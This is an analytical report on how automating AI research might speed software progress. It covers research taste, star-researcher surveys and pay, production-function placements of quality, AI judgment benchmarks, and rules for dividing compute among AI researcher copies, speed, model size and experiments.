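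Many top researchers also rely on others to carry out their ideas. Suppose a lead researcher keeps nine engineers busy, and the company replaces those engineers with nine people as good as the leader. The company now has far more good ideas than it can test. If the new people write code 50 percent faster than the engineers did, the company will test 50 percent more ideas, and any further gain has to come from choosing better ideas to test.

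If one weak step can ruin a project, a company full of stars could gain more than a comparison of individuals suggests. Kremer (1993) models this in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. Suppose a project has five steps, each done by a different person, and a median researcher does a step correctly 70 percent of the time and a star 90 percent. Replacing one median researcher with a star raises the number of successful projects by 29 percent, and replacing all five multiplies it by 3.5.

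### Surveys about AI researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland asked about a whole company, so they didn't have to convert individual output into company output. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked how many times faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median person. The median answer was 6.25, higher than their own earlier guess of 4. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25. If the effects of taste and other skills multiply, that leaves a factor of about 1.9 for engineering and other skills.

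An actual company already has some excellent people, so it would gain less than 6.25-fold. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it already has half of the gain, again measured in ratios, which leaves √6.25, or 2.5, with a range of 1.25 to 5. The 2.5 figure applies when AI systems at the best researcher's level replace today's human staff, but 6.25 applies if a company already runs AI systems that are all at the median researcher's level and upgrades them all to the best researcher's level.

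The halving is a guess, and whether it is reasonable depends on how much a company's best researchers already influence everyone else's work. Suppose quality is lognormal and the best person is one in a thousand. If that person is 6.25 times as good as the median, the average researcher is only 1.19 times as good as the median. A company whose speed depended on average quality would therefore become about 5 times faster if everyone matched the best. A speedup of only 2.5 times makes sense if the best researchers already choose many of the projects that others carry out, which seems likely at a company where a few people decide how to use most of the compute.

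The AI Futures Model, which replaced the AI 2027 forecast, averages the taste of all researchers. It assumes a researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. Under a lognormal distribution, this means taste rises by about 50 percent with each standard deviation, and a researcher at the 90th percentile has 1.7 times the median taste. The developers meant to give the best researchers more weight than a simple average does, but did not get to it in time.

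They also have answers from a survey of 12 people that bear on the shape of the distribution. If taste is lognormal, it should rise by the same percentage per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The median ratio of the first rate to the second was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Both are close to 1, which fits a lognormal distribution like the one Shockley found. The developers warn against putting much weight on such a small survey, and the survey can't show whether the pattern continues above the best human.

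Both surveys collected opinions about situations that nobody has observed. The eight respondents in the earlier one were friends of the forecasters and may share their views about how quickly AI could improve. They may have pictured the best person at their company as someone whose projects had recently succeeded, which would bring luck back into the estimate. Because the question was about research speed, their answers should already account for time spent waiting for experiments. A forecaster who enters 6.25 as extra labor and then reduces it for scarce compute would count that waiting twice.

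The question also doesn't cover the effect of having researchers who are all alike. To account for this, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply their estimate by a factor between 0.28 and 0.95, which they call a wild guess. This lowers the gain of 2.5 to between 0.7 and 2.4. At 0.7, replacing a varied staff with copies of its best member would slow research down.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites the survey of eight in an argument about how easily labor can replace equipment. Economists estimate this from cases where firms had more workers, and Forethought argues that these estimates miss the benefit of smarter workers. The argument is sound even if the true ratio is well below 6. But the paper's sixfold figure does not independently support the AI 2027 forecast, because both figures come from the same eight people.

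### Pay offers

Kokotajlo and Lifland also point to the very high pay of top AI researchers. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) puts Matt Deitke's reported deal with Meta at $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year. According to Fortune (2025), research scientists at Meta earned a median of around $400,000, and stock and bonuses could double or triple base pay for the company's engineers. If the same were true of the scientists, their median total pay would be at most about $1.2 million, and Deitke's yearly pay would be at least 50 times that. According to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI employees typically receive $1.5 million in salary and stock, about a fortieth of Deitke's yearly pay.

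Chinese companies pay on a similar scale. 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese article on the competition for AI talent, reports that a few people on each company's model team earn over 100 million yuan a year, while ordinary researchers earn 2 to 3 million.

These reports give headline values, and people often receive less. A Meta spokesperson said reports of packages worth up to $300 million were false, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a Meta offer that Entrepreneur describes as worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years. 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the full sum depended on top bonuses and exceptional stock performance. Tulloch later joined Meta on undisclosed terms and announced in September 2026 that he was leaving.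 Ruoming Pang, whose package was reportedly worth over $200 million, left Meta after seven months, so he probably collected only part of it.

Even accurate pay figures would overstate how much more research a star does. Rosen (1981) showed in *The Economics of Superstars* that small differences in talent can produce very large differences in pay when one person's work serves a huge market. An AI researcher's decisions can similarly affect a company's whole computing budget. If a company spends $20 billion a year on compute for research, someone who makes that compute 0.3 percent more productive is worth $60 million a year, about what Meta reportedly agreed to pay Deitke. Economists who weight labor by wages would count one such hire as 50 people, even though that person need not do the work of 50 colleagues.

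Companies may also pay for things other than research ability. 宁明亮Seerning (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese column on AI pay, that a buyer bases its offer on how much it would lose if a rival hired the person. The premium then goes to whatever skill is scarcest at the moment, and would disappear if the shortage moved elsewhere. The report by 华尔街见闻 describes companies hiring people for their "recipes", meaning what they learned elsewhere about data, model sizes and failed experiments. A company gains that knowledge once, and would gain little of it from an AI researcher that had learned only the company's own recipes.

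Differences in pay can also understate differences in productivity. In the laboratories Shockley studied, a researcher had to produce 30 to 50 percent more to earn 10 percent more.

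## Whether better researchers add labor or get more from each experiment

The AI Futures Project assumes that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much from each experiment as the median researcher. Even if that ratio is right, a forecaster has to decide where it belongs in the production function. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, a workforce that is 3.7 times as good makes software progress 1.5 times as fast if quality counts as extra copies, 1.9 times as fast if it counts as speed, and 3.7 times as fast if it multiplies the yield of all research.

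The choice matters even more for AI systems that surpass people. At the same ratio, the project's "superintelligent AI researcher" would be about 51 times (3.7³) as good as the median human.

| Where quality q enters | Effect on rate of progress | At q = 3.7 | At q = 51 | Median researchers needed to match one researcher with q = 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | q^(αλ) | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Speed | q^α | 1.9 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
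| Yield of all research | q | 3.7 | 51 | 78 |

### What each placement assumes

If quality counts as copies, one excellent researcher is equivalent to 3.7 median researchers working in parallel, who lose some of their output to duplicated work and meetings. A forecaster who weights headcount by wages and then applies λ to the total makes this assumption. It is hard to defend for one person, who doesn't duplicate her own work, but it might be roughly right for a whole staff of excellent researchers who all want to try the same few ideas.

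If quality counts as speed, an excellent researcher finishes in one week the reasoning that takes a median colleague 3.7 weeks, for instance because her first attempt usually works. This description fits debugging and mathematical proofs. But she runs the same experiments as her colleague and waits as long for them, so the exponent α still reduces her advantage.

If quality multiplies yield, each experiment produces 3.7 times as much improvement with the same chips and hours of work. Neither exponent applies, because a better choice of experiments gets more out of both compute and labor. This is how research taste enters both the simple production function and the AI Futures Model.

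Better researchers probably have more than one advantage. If a 3.7-fold advantage came equally from working faster and from choosing better experiments, each would contribute a factor of 1.9, and the rate of progress would rise about 2.7 times.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats quality in a fourth way, as the productivity of machines at the research tasks they perform. People and other equipment therefore still limit progress. In his main example, machines account for a third of research spending, and it is fairly hard for strong performance on one task to make up for weak performance on another. Making the machines 3.7 times as productive then makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and making them infinitely productive makes it only 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over 90 percent of the tasks that people now do, that limit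 would rise to 225 times. Jones's low limits therefore apply to AI that does part of the research and are less informative about the full automation benchmark.

### Converting capability into copies

Forethought measures all software improvements in equally useful copies, so it needs a rate for converting capability into copies. It considers a laboratory that doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice as much effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses 2. Each doubling of effective training compute is then equivalent to having four times as many copies, which speeds up progress by about 52 percent (4^0.3). The speedup would be 42 percent at 1.7 doublings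 and 68 percent at 2.5.

Greenblatt's estimates allow a rough check of Forethought's conversion rate, though both are guesses. He estimates that a million-fold increase in effective compute would give 1,000 times as many copies, and suggests that each copy might think 4 times faster and exceed the top human expert by three times the gap between top and median experts. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, which Forethought's rate converts into 40 doublings of copies. In the production function, those 40 doublings speed up progress about 4,000 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Greenblatt's extra copies and speed account for a factor of 16, so better capability has to account for the remaining factor of about 250. If capability multiplies the yield of each experiment, it contributes a factor of 244 when the best expert is 6.25 times as good as the median, the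 figure from the AI 2027 survey of eight people, but only 51 when the ratio is 3.7. Forethought's rate is therefore consistent with a large gap between human researchers, but with the smaller gap it seems to overstate the speedup about fivefold.

The right conversion rate also depends on how much efficiency copies lose by working in parallel. If a better model speeds up progress by 52 percent, matching it takes a great many copies when each extra copy adds almost nothing. Forethought's simulation varies the exponent on parallel labor from 0.15 to 0.6 without adjusting the conversion rate. As a result, the same better model speeds up progress by 23 percent at the low end and 130 percent at the high end, although heavy duplication among copies is no reason to expect a smarter researcher to be less useful.

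How capability is converted into labor has a large effect on whether progress accelerates after full automation. Forethought expects acceleration if software doubles more than once for each doubling of total research effort. Its starting estimate, from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, is 1.4 doublings. Counting capability gains as additional copies raises this to 2.8, and gains from techniques applied after initial training raise it to 4. Forethought then lowers it to 1.7 because experiment compute would stop growing, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen over time.

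As a check, Forethought repeats the estimate without capability gains, counting only the ability to run more copies on the same chips, and gets 1 to 2. It concludes that acceleration is still fairly likely. But this check leaves out the reductions for fixed compute. Applying them in the same proportion would give about 0.4 to 0.8, and progress would slow. Forethought's case for acceleration therefore depends more on the capability conversion than the check suggests.

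### Improvements that weaker researchers can't reach

Some capability gains may not be equivalent to any number of copies. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an AI agent picks faster but reaches only the lower ones.

Suppose an agent can find only 60 percent of the possible improvements, and each week it finds half of those still within its reach. A person can find any of them but needs four weeks to find half of what remains. After two weeks the agent has found 45 percent of the improvements and the person 29 percent. After eight weeks the person has found 75 percent, and the agent has almost reached its limit of 60 percent. A thousand such agents would reach that limit sooner but would not exceed it.

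This makes the value of an agent depend on what other agents have already done. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that as of March 2026 an agent could improve a leading algorithm by as much as a professional could in about a week, according to one passage, or about a month, according to another. Running the agent twice would not double the improvement, because the first run would already have found most of what the second could find.

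The evidence offered for the model includes a public contest to train GPT-2, a small language model, as fast as possible. Over 77 records, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a new training method invented by people, cut it by 21 percent in one step, while two improvements made with AI systems saved about 1.2 and 0.9 percent. In a separate project, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an AI agent try about 700 changes to a similar program over two days. About 20 of them helped, together making training about 11 percent faster. Karpathy had missed these changes, but he did not consider them groundbreaking.

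The model leaves out experiment compute and is probably too strict about which ideas agents can reach, since an agent might occasionally find a deep idea by chance. But it gives a good reason not to convert a large capability gap into a number of copies, because the number needed may be infinite.

### Choosing better experiments

*Pseudocode for the model*, a working document for a simulation of AI research, models taste simply. The simulation has ten research teams and a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, which differ in value and in how long they take to design, program, run and analyze. A team with taste T draws T experiments at random and runs the one with the most value for the time researchers would spend on it.

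Suppose a team can run one of four experiments, which take equally long and would improve training efficiency by 0, 1, 2 and 9 percent. If it chooses at random, it gains 3 percent on average. With perfect judgment, it gains 9 percent, three times as much, from the same number of runs. If it can recognize only the worthless experiment and chooses at random among the rest, it gains 4 percent on average.

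Each additional candidate experiment considered helps less than the one before. The table compares perfect judgment with random choice in two cases. In the first, one experiment in five works and all successes are equally valuable. In the second, the value of experiments follows an exponential distribution, so most yield little and a few yield several times the average.

| Candidates considered | Yield if one in five works | Yield if values vary more widely |
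|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| 64 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The T in the pseudocode therefore differs from the T in the production function. A team that considers four candidates gets only two or three times the yield.

When compute is scarce, hiring more researchers is a poor substitute for research taste. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much because they arrive at the same two insights, so a star who is only 1.5 times as good is worth more than a large team of them.

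Taste also requires that researchers can tell something about an experiment's value before running it. Cunningham (2025) points out in the draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* that if the value of each idea is random, AI can't help choose between ideas, and the ability to test them limits progress. If similar ideas tend to have similar results, good judgment can save a lot of testing. AI research seems to fall between these two cases, since researchers predict some results but still run the experiments.

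The production function separates taste from speed, but thinking faster can also improve a researcher's choices somewhat. A researcher who thinks four times faster can examine four proposals in the time a colleague takes to examine one. This helps only until she has learned all she can by thinking and needs new results.

### Whose taste counts

In the AI Futures Model, the rate of software progress is proportional to research taste times experiment throughput, which measures how much experimental work the company completes with its coding labor and compute. Each doubling of effective compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations on the model's lognormal scale of human taste.

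Better coding matters less once a company is short of experiment compute, but better research taste gets more from the same compute. This is why the AI Futures Project expects taste to drive any intelligence explosion, while Forethought concentrates on gains in efficiency. Suppose each doubling of effective compute improves taste by 30 percent, and each doubling requires 20 percent more research effort than the last. Each doubling would then take about 8 percent less time than the one before, even with no more coding labor or chips.

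A company's taste also depends on who chooses its experiments. The model averages the taste of the whole staff, and AI systems replace the people they surpass. With the default values, average human taste is about 1.09 times the median. An AI with median taste would replace the weaker half of the staff and raise the average to 1.23, an improvement of 12 percent. An AI at the 99.9th percentile would raise it to about 3.7, or 3.4 times the human average.

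If the best person in a staff of 1,000 already chose every experiment, the company would have a taste of 3.7 from the start. Neither the first AI nor the second would then raise that figure, though both might still help by coding or thinking faster. The model's whole 3.4-fold gain comes from assuming that weaker researchers choose their own experiments.

Actual companies probably fall between these extremes. Suppose the ten best of 1,000 researchers direct half the compute and the other researchers direct the rest. The ten have an average taste of about 3.1, and the company's compute-weighted average is about 2.1. Switching to AI researchers with a taste of 3.7 would then make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

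A more accurate model would have to track how much compute each person and each AI controls. It would also have to allow for people and AI systems making better choices together than separately, which the AI Futures Model doesn't do. For example, a person might reject an AI's worst proposals even if the AI has better taste on average.

### Difficulties with taste

The AI Futures Model extends the human curve far beyond any human. In the model, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would get about 45 times as much from each experiment. A ceiling on taste slows this growth, but nobody has data on whether such an AI would choose experiments that much better.

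How much more a better researcher can get from each experiment depends partly on which experiments are available. If one in five of a laboratory's experiments already works and all successes are equally valuable, perfect taste in choosing experiments can multiply its yield by at most five. A 45-fold gain requires a steady supply of experiments worth at least 45 times as much as a median researcher's typical choice. The GPT-2 contest suggests that improvements vary widely, since Muon saved about 20 times as much as either of the AI-assisted changes. But contestants learned this only by testing the changes, and a researcher would have to recognize an improvement as large as Muon before testing it.

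Researchers may also need experiments to keep their taste current. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes a loop in which taste guides the choice of experiments and their results improve taste. Suppose a researcher learns from 100 experiments a year, and half of what she knows goes out of date each year. If progress becomes ten times faster with the same number of experiments a year, half her knowledge goes out of date in about five weeks, during which she sees only ten new results. Her taste would get worse unless old lessons carried over to new methods.

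AI researchers would be partly protected from this because every copy can read the results of every experiment in the company, while a person follows only a few. Even so, a forecaster who lets taste grow with effective compute and holds experiment compute fixed should allow for some loss, which the production function leaves out because it treats T and C as independent.

Taste is also hard to separate from coding skill. Suppose 40 percent of a laboratory's ideas are good, but bugs make half of the good ones appear to fail. Eliminating those bugs through better coding would raise the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, and someone who saw only the results might conclude that the researchers' taste had doubled. A forecaster who counted the gain as both better coding and better taste would overestimate progress.

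METR's simpler forecasting model does not separate research taste from coding. Thomas Kwa, who built it, considers early research taste continuous with the planning that coding requires, and ignores later taste. This saves about six parameters, but Kwa acknowledges that progress could be faster than the model predicts if superhuman taste makes research much more efficient. The researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) did distinguish engineering from coming up with ideas, and expected engineering to be easier to automate. Separating taste from coding seems worthwhile in forecasts of what happens after AI can do all the coding, when taste may be most of what is left to improve.

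### Tests of AI judgment

Researchers have tested AI judgment against citations, experimental results and the opinions of experienced people. TastyBench (2025) uses citations. It draws on 38 papers from early 2024 about improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It showed AI models descriptions of two projects at a time, without results, and asked which one to pursue. It then compared the resulting ranking with how quickly the papers gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Even when Gemini saw each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.525 with the citation ranking.

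A reader of *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, a post about TastyBench, asked in a comment whether a human researcher could score well on the test. Without a human score, the test can't show that AI has worse taste than people. Citations also depend on fame and fashion, which have little to do with how much a method improves AI.

Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used experimental results instead. They asked human experts and models to predict which of two ideas from published papers would do better on a set of benchmarks. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9 percent of the time, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained for the task was right 64.4 percent of the time. Over all fields, the trained system was right 77 percent of the time, while models without the training did no better than chance. So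 companies may be able to train this kind of taste in areas where they have plenty of past results.

A research idea can seem good to reviewers but work poorly when someone tries it. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) found that reviewers considered AI-generated research ideas more novel than ideas from human experts. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either an AI or a human expert. The researchers each spent over 100 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, which erased the AI's earlier lead. People carried out both kinds of idea, so the AI's coding ability doesn't explain the result. However, the AI models in the experiment are now about two years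 old.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tests whether AI models share the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers. Ten researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, strongly preferred one to the other. Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference 77 percent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, and the other 18 models were within the range expected from guessing.

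Fable 5's score of 60 percent on 92 pairs is only about two standard errors above chance, and one of 19 models could easily do that well by luck. But its score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and rose by the same amount in a second version of the test, where it scored proposals one at a time. These gains are better evidence that it has some real judgment, and that faster thinking partly makes up for weaker taste. The newest model in the test is Claude Opus 5, so the results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

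The human figure of 77 percent also needs care, because the researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before discussion and without selecting confident judgments. Baig and colleagues found that the largest sources of disagreement in the discussions were different expectations about what would work (23 percent) and different views of what matters (21 percent). In 17 percent of cases, somebody had misread the proposal. The low agreement, like the experts' score of 48.9 percent in the earlier test, suggests that people have little ability to choose between ordinary proposals. If the best researchers do get 3.7 times as much from each experiment, much of their advantage probably comes from thinking of better ideas or avoiding whole directions that won't work, which these tests don't measure.

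Small differences in accuracy can matter a good deal. Suppose only one of four proposals is any good, and a laboratory picks a winner by comparing them in pairs over two rounds. A judge who is right 77 percent of the time, the human rate, picks the good one 59 percent of the time (0.77²). A judge who is right 60 percent of the time, Fable 5's rate, picks it 36 percent of the time, and a coin toss picks it 25 percent of the time. An AI at Fable 5's level would then get about 61 percent of the human yield (36/59). If AI researchers with that handicap chose all the experiments in the full automation benchmark, the speedup in software progress would fall from 15 to about 9. The handicap would be smaller on ordinary proposals, where people do little better than chance, and larger if AI systems are also worse at thinking of ideas.

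## Dividing compute among copies, speed, larger models and experiments

A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't choose the number, speed and quality of its AI researchers separately. More copies, faster copies and larger models all use computing power that could otherwise run experiments. Leaving aside the chips that train new models or serve customers, the laboratory's budget is

K = N × s × p + C

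K is the total compute for research, N × s is the amount of thinking the copies do, p is the compute each unit of thinking takes, and C is the compute left for experiments. p rises with both the model's speed and its size.

Combining this budget with the simple production function gives three rules for dividing the compute. These rules are original to this report, no forecaster has tested them, and they have the same weaknesses as the production function. The numbers below use α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 unless otherwise noted.

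### Why faster thinking costs more per token

Chips generate tokens in steps. In each step, they read the model's weights once and produce one token for every instance in the batch. By Epoch AI's figures, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips takes at least 0.9 milliseconds to read the weights of Kimi K2.6 for a large batch. With a smaller batch, the chips finish each step sooner because they have fewer contexts to read and less arithmetic to do, but they produce fewer tokens each time they read the weights.

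A company can run a model faster by spreading it over more chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates the gain in speed and the added cost. If chips could exchange results instantly, eight times as many chips would write four times as fast, and each token would cost only twice as much. In practice, the chips have to combine their partial results about four times in each layer, and these exchanges happen one after another. On H100s, each exchange takes at least 7 microseconds, and starting each calculation takes another 4. A model with 80 layers needs 320 exchanges per token, which take about 3.5 milliseconds, so it can't write more than about 290 tokens a second this way, however many chips it uses.

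Speculative decoding partly avoids this limit. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Erdil estimates that this can double the speed at the same cost per token. Speed also falls roughly with the square root of model size, so a model four times as large generates tokens about half as fast.

Analyses of newer hardware disagree about what limits the top speed. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to test runs, it needed a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which would allow at most 200 steps a second. That supports Erdil's emphasis on delays, although the 5 milliseconds may include other things the calculation leaves out. *RoofLang* (2026), which models several kinds of chips, finds that top speed depends mainly on how fast the chips can read the weights needed for each token. If so, faster memory would make AI researchers much faster, whereas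 in Erdil's analysis, doubling memory speed shortens the time per token by only about 20 percent when contexts are short.

Large racks also lose most of their advantage at high speeds. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares chips in 72-chip racks with similar chips in groups of eight. At 60 tokens a second per user, each chip in the large rack produces almost three times as many tokens as a chip in a group of eight. At 130 tokens a second, the advantage is nearly gone because the batch is small enough to fit on eight chips.

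### How much speed to buy

Suppose a laboratory makes its copies one percent faster, which raises the compute needed per token by e percent. Each copy then uses about 1 + e percent more compute, so the laboratory must run about that many percent fewer copies. The extra speed raises serial labor by one percent, and the loss of copies lowers it by λ × (1 + e) percent. These effects cancel when e is (1 − λ)/λ, so the laboratory should increase speed until e reaches that value, which is 0.67 at a λ of 0.6.

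Speed costs much more on actual hardware than it would if communication between chips took no time. In that case, one percent more speed would cost only 0.5 percent more per token, and the laboratory should keep buying speed without limit. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, publishes the cost per token at several speeds in *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*. Its similar page, *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, uses recorded sessions of coding agents. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) gives the output of eight Blackwell chips at different speeds. The last column of the table is calculated from these figures.

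| Model and hardware | Tokens a second per instance | Rise in cost per token | Extra cost per token for one percent more speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi, 72-chip Blackwell rack | 64 to 141 | 12-fold | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheaper of two Blackwell systems at each speed | 70 to 151 | 13-fold | 3.4% |
| Nemotron Super, eight Blackwell chips, long outputs | 100 to 150 | 2.5-fold | 2.2% |

SemiAnalysis warns that its costs are not fully comparable between setups, because some count only the chips that handle one stage of the work. But every figure in the last column is at least three times the rule's limit of 0.67 percent. At a λ of 0.6, a laboratory should therefore run its researchers at no more than about 60 to 100 tokens a second on this hardware. By Dean's estimate of human thought, 60 tokens a second is five to six times human speed, far below the 30 times in the full automation benchmark.

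Prices for fast service lead to a similar answer, though they include profit margins. The first fast version of Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.5 times as fast and cost up to six times as much, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. At those prices, a laboratory with a fixed budget would get about half as much serial labor as at standard speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* now lists $50 per million output tokens for Opus 5, for up to 2.5 times the speed. If the standard price is still the $25 charged for Opus 4.6, the fast version costs twice as much and yields about 5 percent less serial labor at a λ of 0.6, but 12 percent more at 0.5. Fast mode mainly speeds up writing, so an agent that spends much of its time reading or running programs would gain less.

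Ordinary customers seem willing to pay more for speed than this rule would justify, perhaps partly because a person is often waiting for the answer. Erdil found that the speeds companies offered made sense if customers valued a token in proportion to roughly the cube of its speed. A laboratory would share that preference only if λ were about 0.25.

Forecasts of very fast researchers make more sense with a lower λ. Greenblatt used 0.3 for large numbers of researchers, or 0.2 in an alternative pair of values. Under the rule, one percent more speed then justifies 2.3 or 4 percent more cost, which is enough for most of the speeds in the table. Different chips could also make speed cheaper. On Dean's hypothetical custom chips, making each copy 30 times faster cuts total output about 15-fold. That is 0.8 percent more cost for each percent of speed, which is close to break-even when λ is 0.6.

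But current chips may not reach the forecast speeds at any price. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, no system with results for DeepSeek V4 Pro on recorded agent sessions reaches 200 tokens a second per user, and thirty times human speed would require about 340.

The speed rule can give a speed that is too low or too high. If a laboratory has reached the limit on useful copies, more copies would add nothing, and it should run the ones it has as fast as it can. If its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, faster thinking adds less than the production function implies. Running every copy at the same speed may also waste compute. When fifty agents are waiting for one to fix a shared program, the laboratory should run that agent fast and leave the others at the most compute-efficient speed.

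### How large a model to run

A larger model may be a better researcher, but it uses more compute per token. If compute per token rises by one percent, the laboratory runs one percent fewer copies, which slows progress by αλ percent. If quality multiplies the yield of all research, the laboratory should enlarge the model until one percent more compute per token raises quality by only αλ percent, or 0.3 percent.

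By this rule, a model that needs four times as much compute to run has to be 1.5 times as good (4^0.3) to be worth using. It has to be 2.3 times as good if quality counts as speed, and four times as good if quality counts as copies. A laboratory therefore can't decide whether to use the larger model until it knows how quality contributes to research.

Compressing a model can also trade quality for more output. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* reports that its compressed model produces about twice as many tokens as the original on the same chips, at 100 tokens a second per user and with long outputs. If quality multiplies yield, a laboratory should keep the original only if it makes research at least 24 percent more productive than the compressed model would.

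The rule leaves out the lower speed of larger models. If the compute needed to run a model is proportional to its size, and its speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its size, quality has to rise by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent increase in that compute.

The rule also leaves out training, which is probably the more important omission. Companies usually train larger models on more data, so doubling the training compute gives a model about 1.4 times as large. Under the rule, a model of that size justifies the extra compute needed to run it if it improves research taste by at least 11 percent (1.4^0.3). If each doubling of training compute improved research taste by 30 percent, a laboratory following the rule would keep choosing larger models until it ran out of compute to train them.

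### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A laboratory can also get better work from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try several times. Longer reasoning reduces serial speed by delaying the next step. If a model writes one percent more tokens for each step, progress slows by α percent, and quality has to rise by at least 0.5 percent to compensate. Parallel attempts use more copies but add no delay, so they need a gain of only 0.3 percent. Both figures assume that quality multiplies the yield of all research.

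Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 10 percent chance of success, and the laboratory can recognize a correct answer without using any resources. At least one of twenty attempts will succeed 88 percent of the time, and under the 0.3 percent threshold the laboratory should stop at about that number. If solving the problem only replaces some ordinary labor, as it might in routine coding, higher quality is equivalent to more copies, and the laboratory would get more from starting another problem than from making a second attempt. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so later attempts usually help less than this calculation implies.

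Measurements suggest that the value of extra reasoning varies widely between tasks. On METR's RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts who had two hours. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that with more time, the people kept improving while the models leveled off. Those models are about two years old, but the 2026 tests by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also found uneven gains. Working 12 times longer improved GPT-6 Astra's score on only 23 percent of tasks, and it would have to make the model's research about 3.5 times as good (12^0.5) to be worthwhile. On the computer-use task, four times as much time raised Fable 5.1's score 2.8-fold, from 36 to 100 percent, which is more than the twofold gain required.

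Repeated attempts can also find improvements when a computer can check the results. In Karpathy's 2026 project, about 20 of an agent's 700 changes helped. But checking each change took a training run, which for large models could cost far more than the tokens the agent used to propose the change.

Extra reasoning should therefore help most with the few decisions that direct many experiments. Suppose a researcher spends 5 percent of its tokens choosing between proposals, and reasoning ten times longer about those choices raises its accuracy from chance to the 60 percent that Claude Fable 5 reached in the test by Baig and colleagues. The researcher then uses 45 percent more tokens in total, which slows progress by 17 percent. But when one of four proposals is good, its chance of choosing it rises from 25 to 36 percent. The net gain is about 20 percent, and it would be larger if the researcher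 could do the extra reasoning while waiting for other experiments.

### Researchers or experiments

One percent more compute for running AI researchers raises progress by αλ, or 0.3 percent, while one percent more for experiments raises it by 1 − α, or 0.5 percent. The laboratory should divide its compute in proportion to these numbers, which gives researchers a share of αλ/(αλ + 1 − α), or 37.5 percent.

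Missing this target by a moderate amount slows progress only slightly. In the production function, a laboratory that gives researchers 20 percent of its compute makes progress 6 percent more slowly than it could, and one that gives them 60 percent makes progress 8 percent more slowly. At 5 percent, progress is about a third slower. The target is more sensitive to the exponents, which are uncertain. If λ is 0.3, or if α is one third, the best share falls to 23 percent.

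The share rule assumes that extra researchers always find something useful to do. Suppose a laboratory has a million H100s for research but has useful work for at most 100,000 AI researchers thinking at human speed. At Greenblatt's rate of about 1.7 such researchers per chip, running them takes only 6 percent of the compute, and the rest should go to experiments. The best share for AI researchers would also be lower if labor can't easily replace experiments, or if many human employees still do some of the research.

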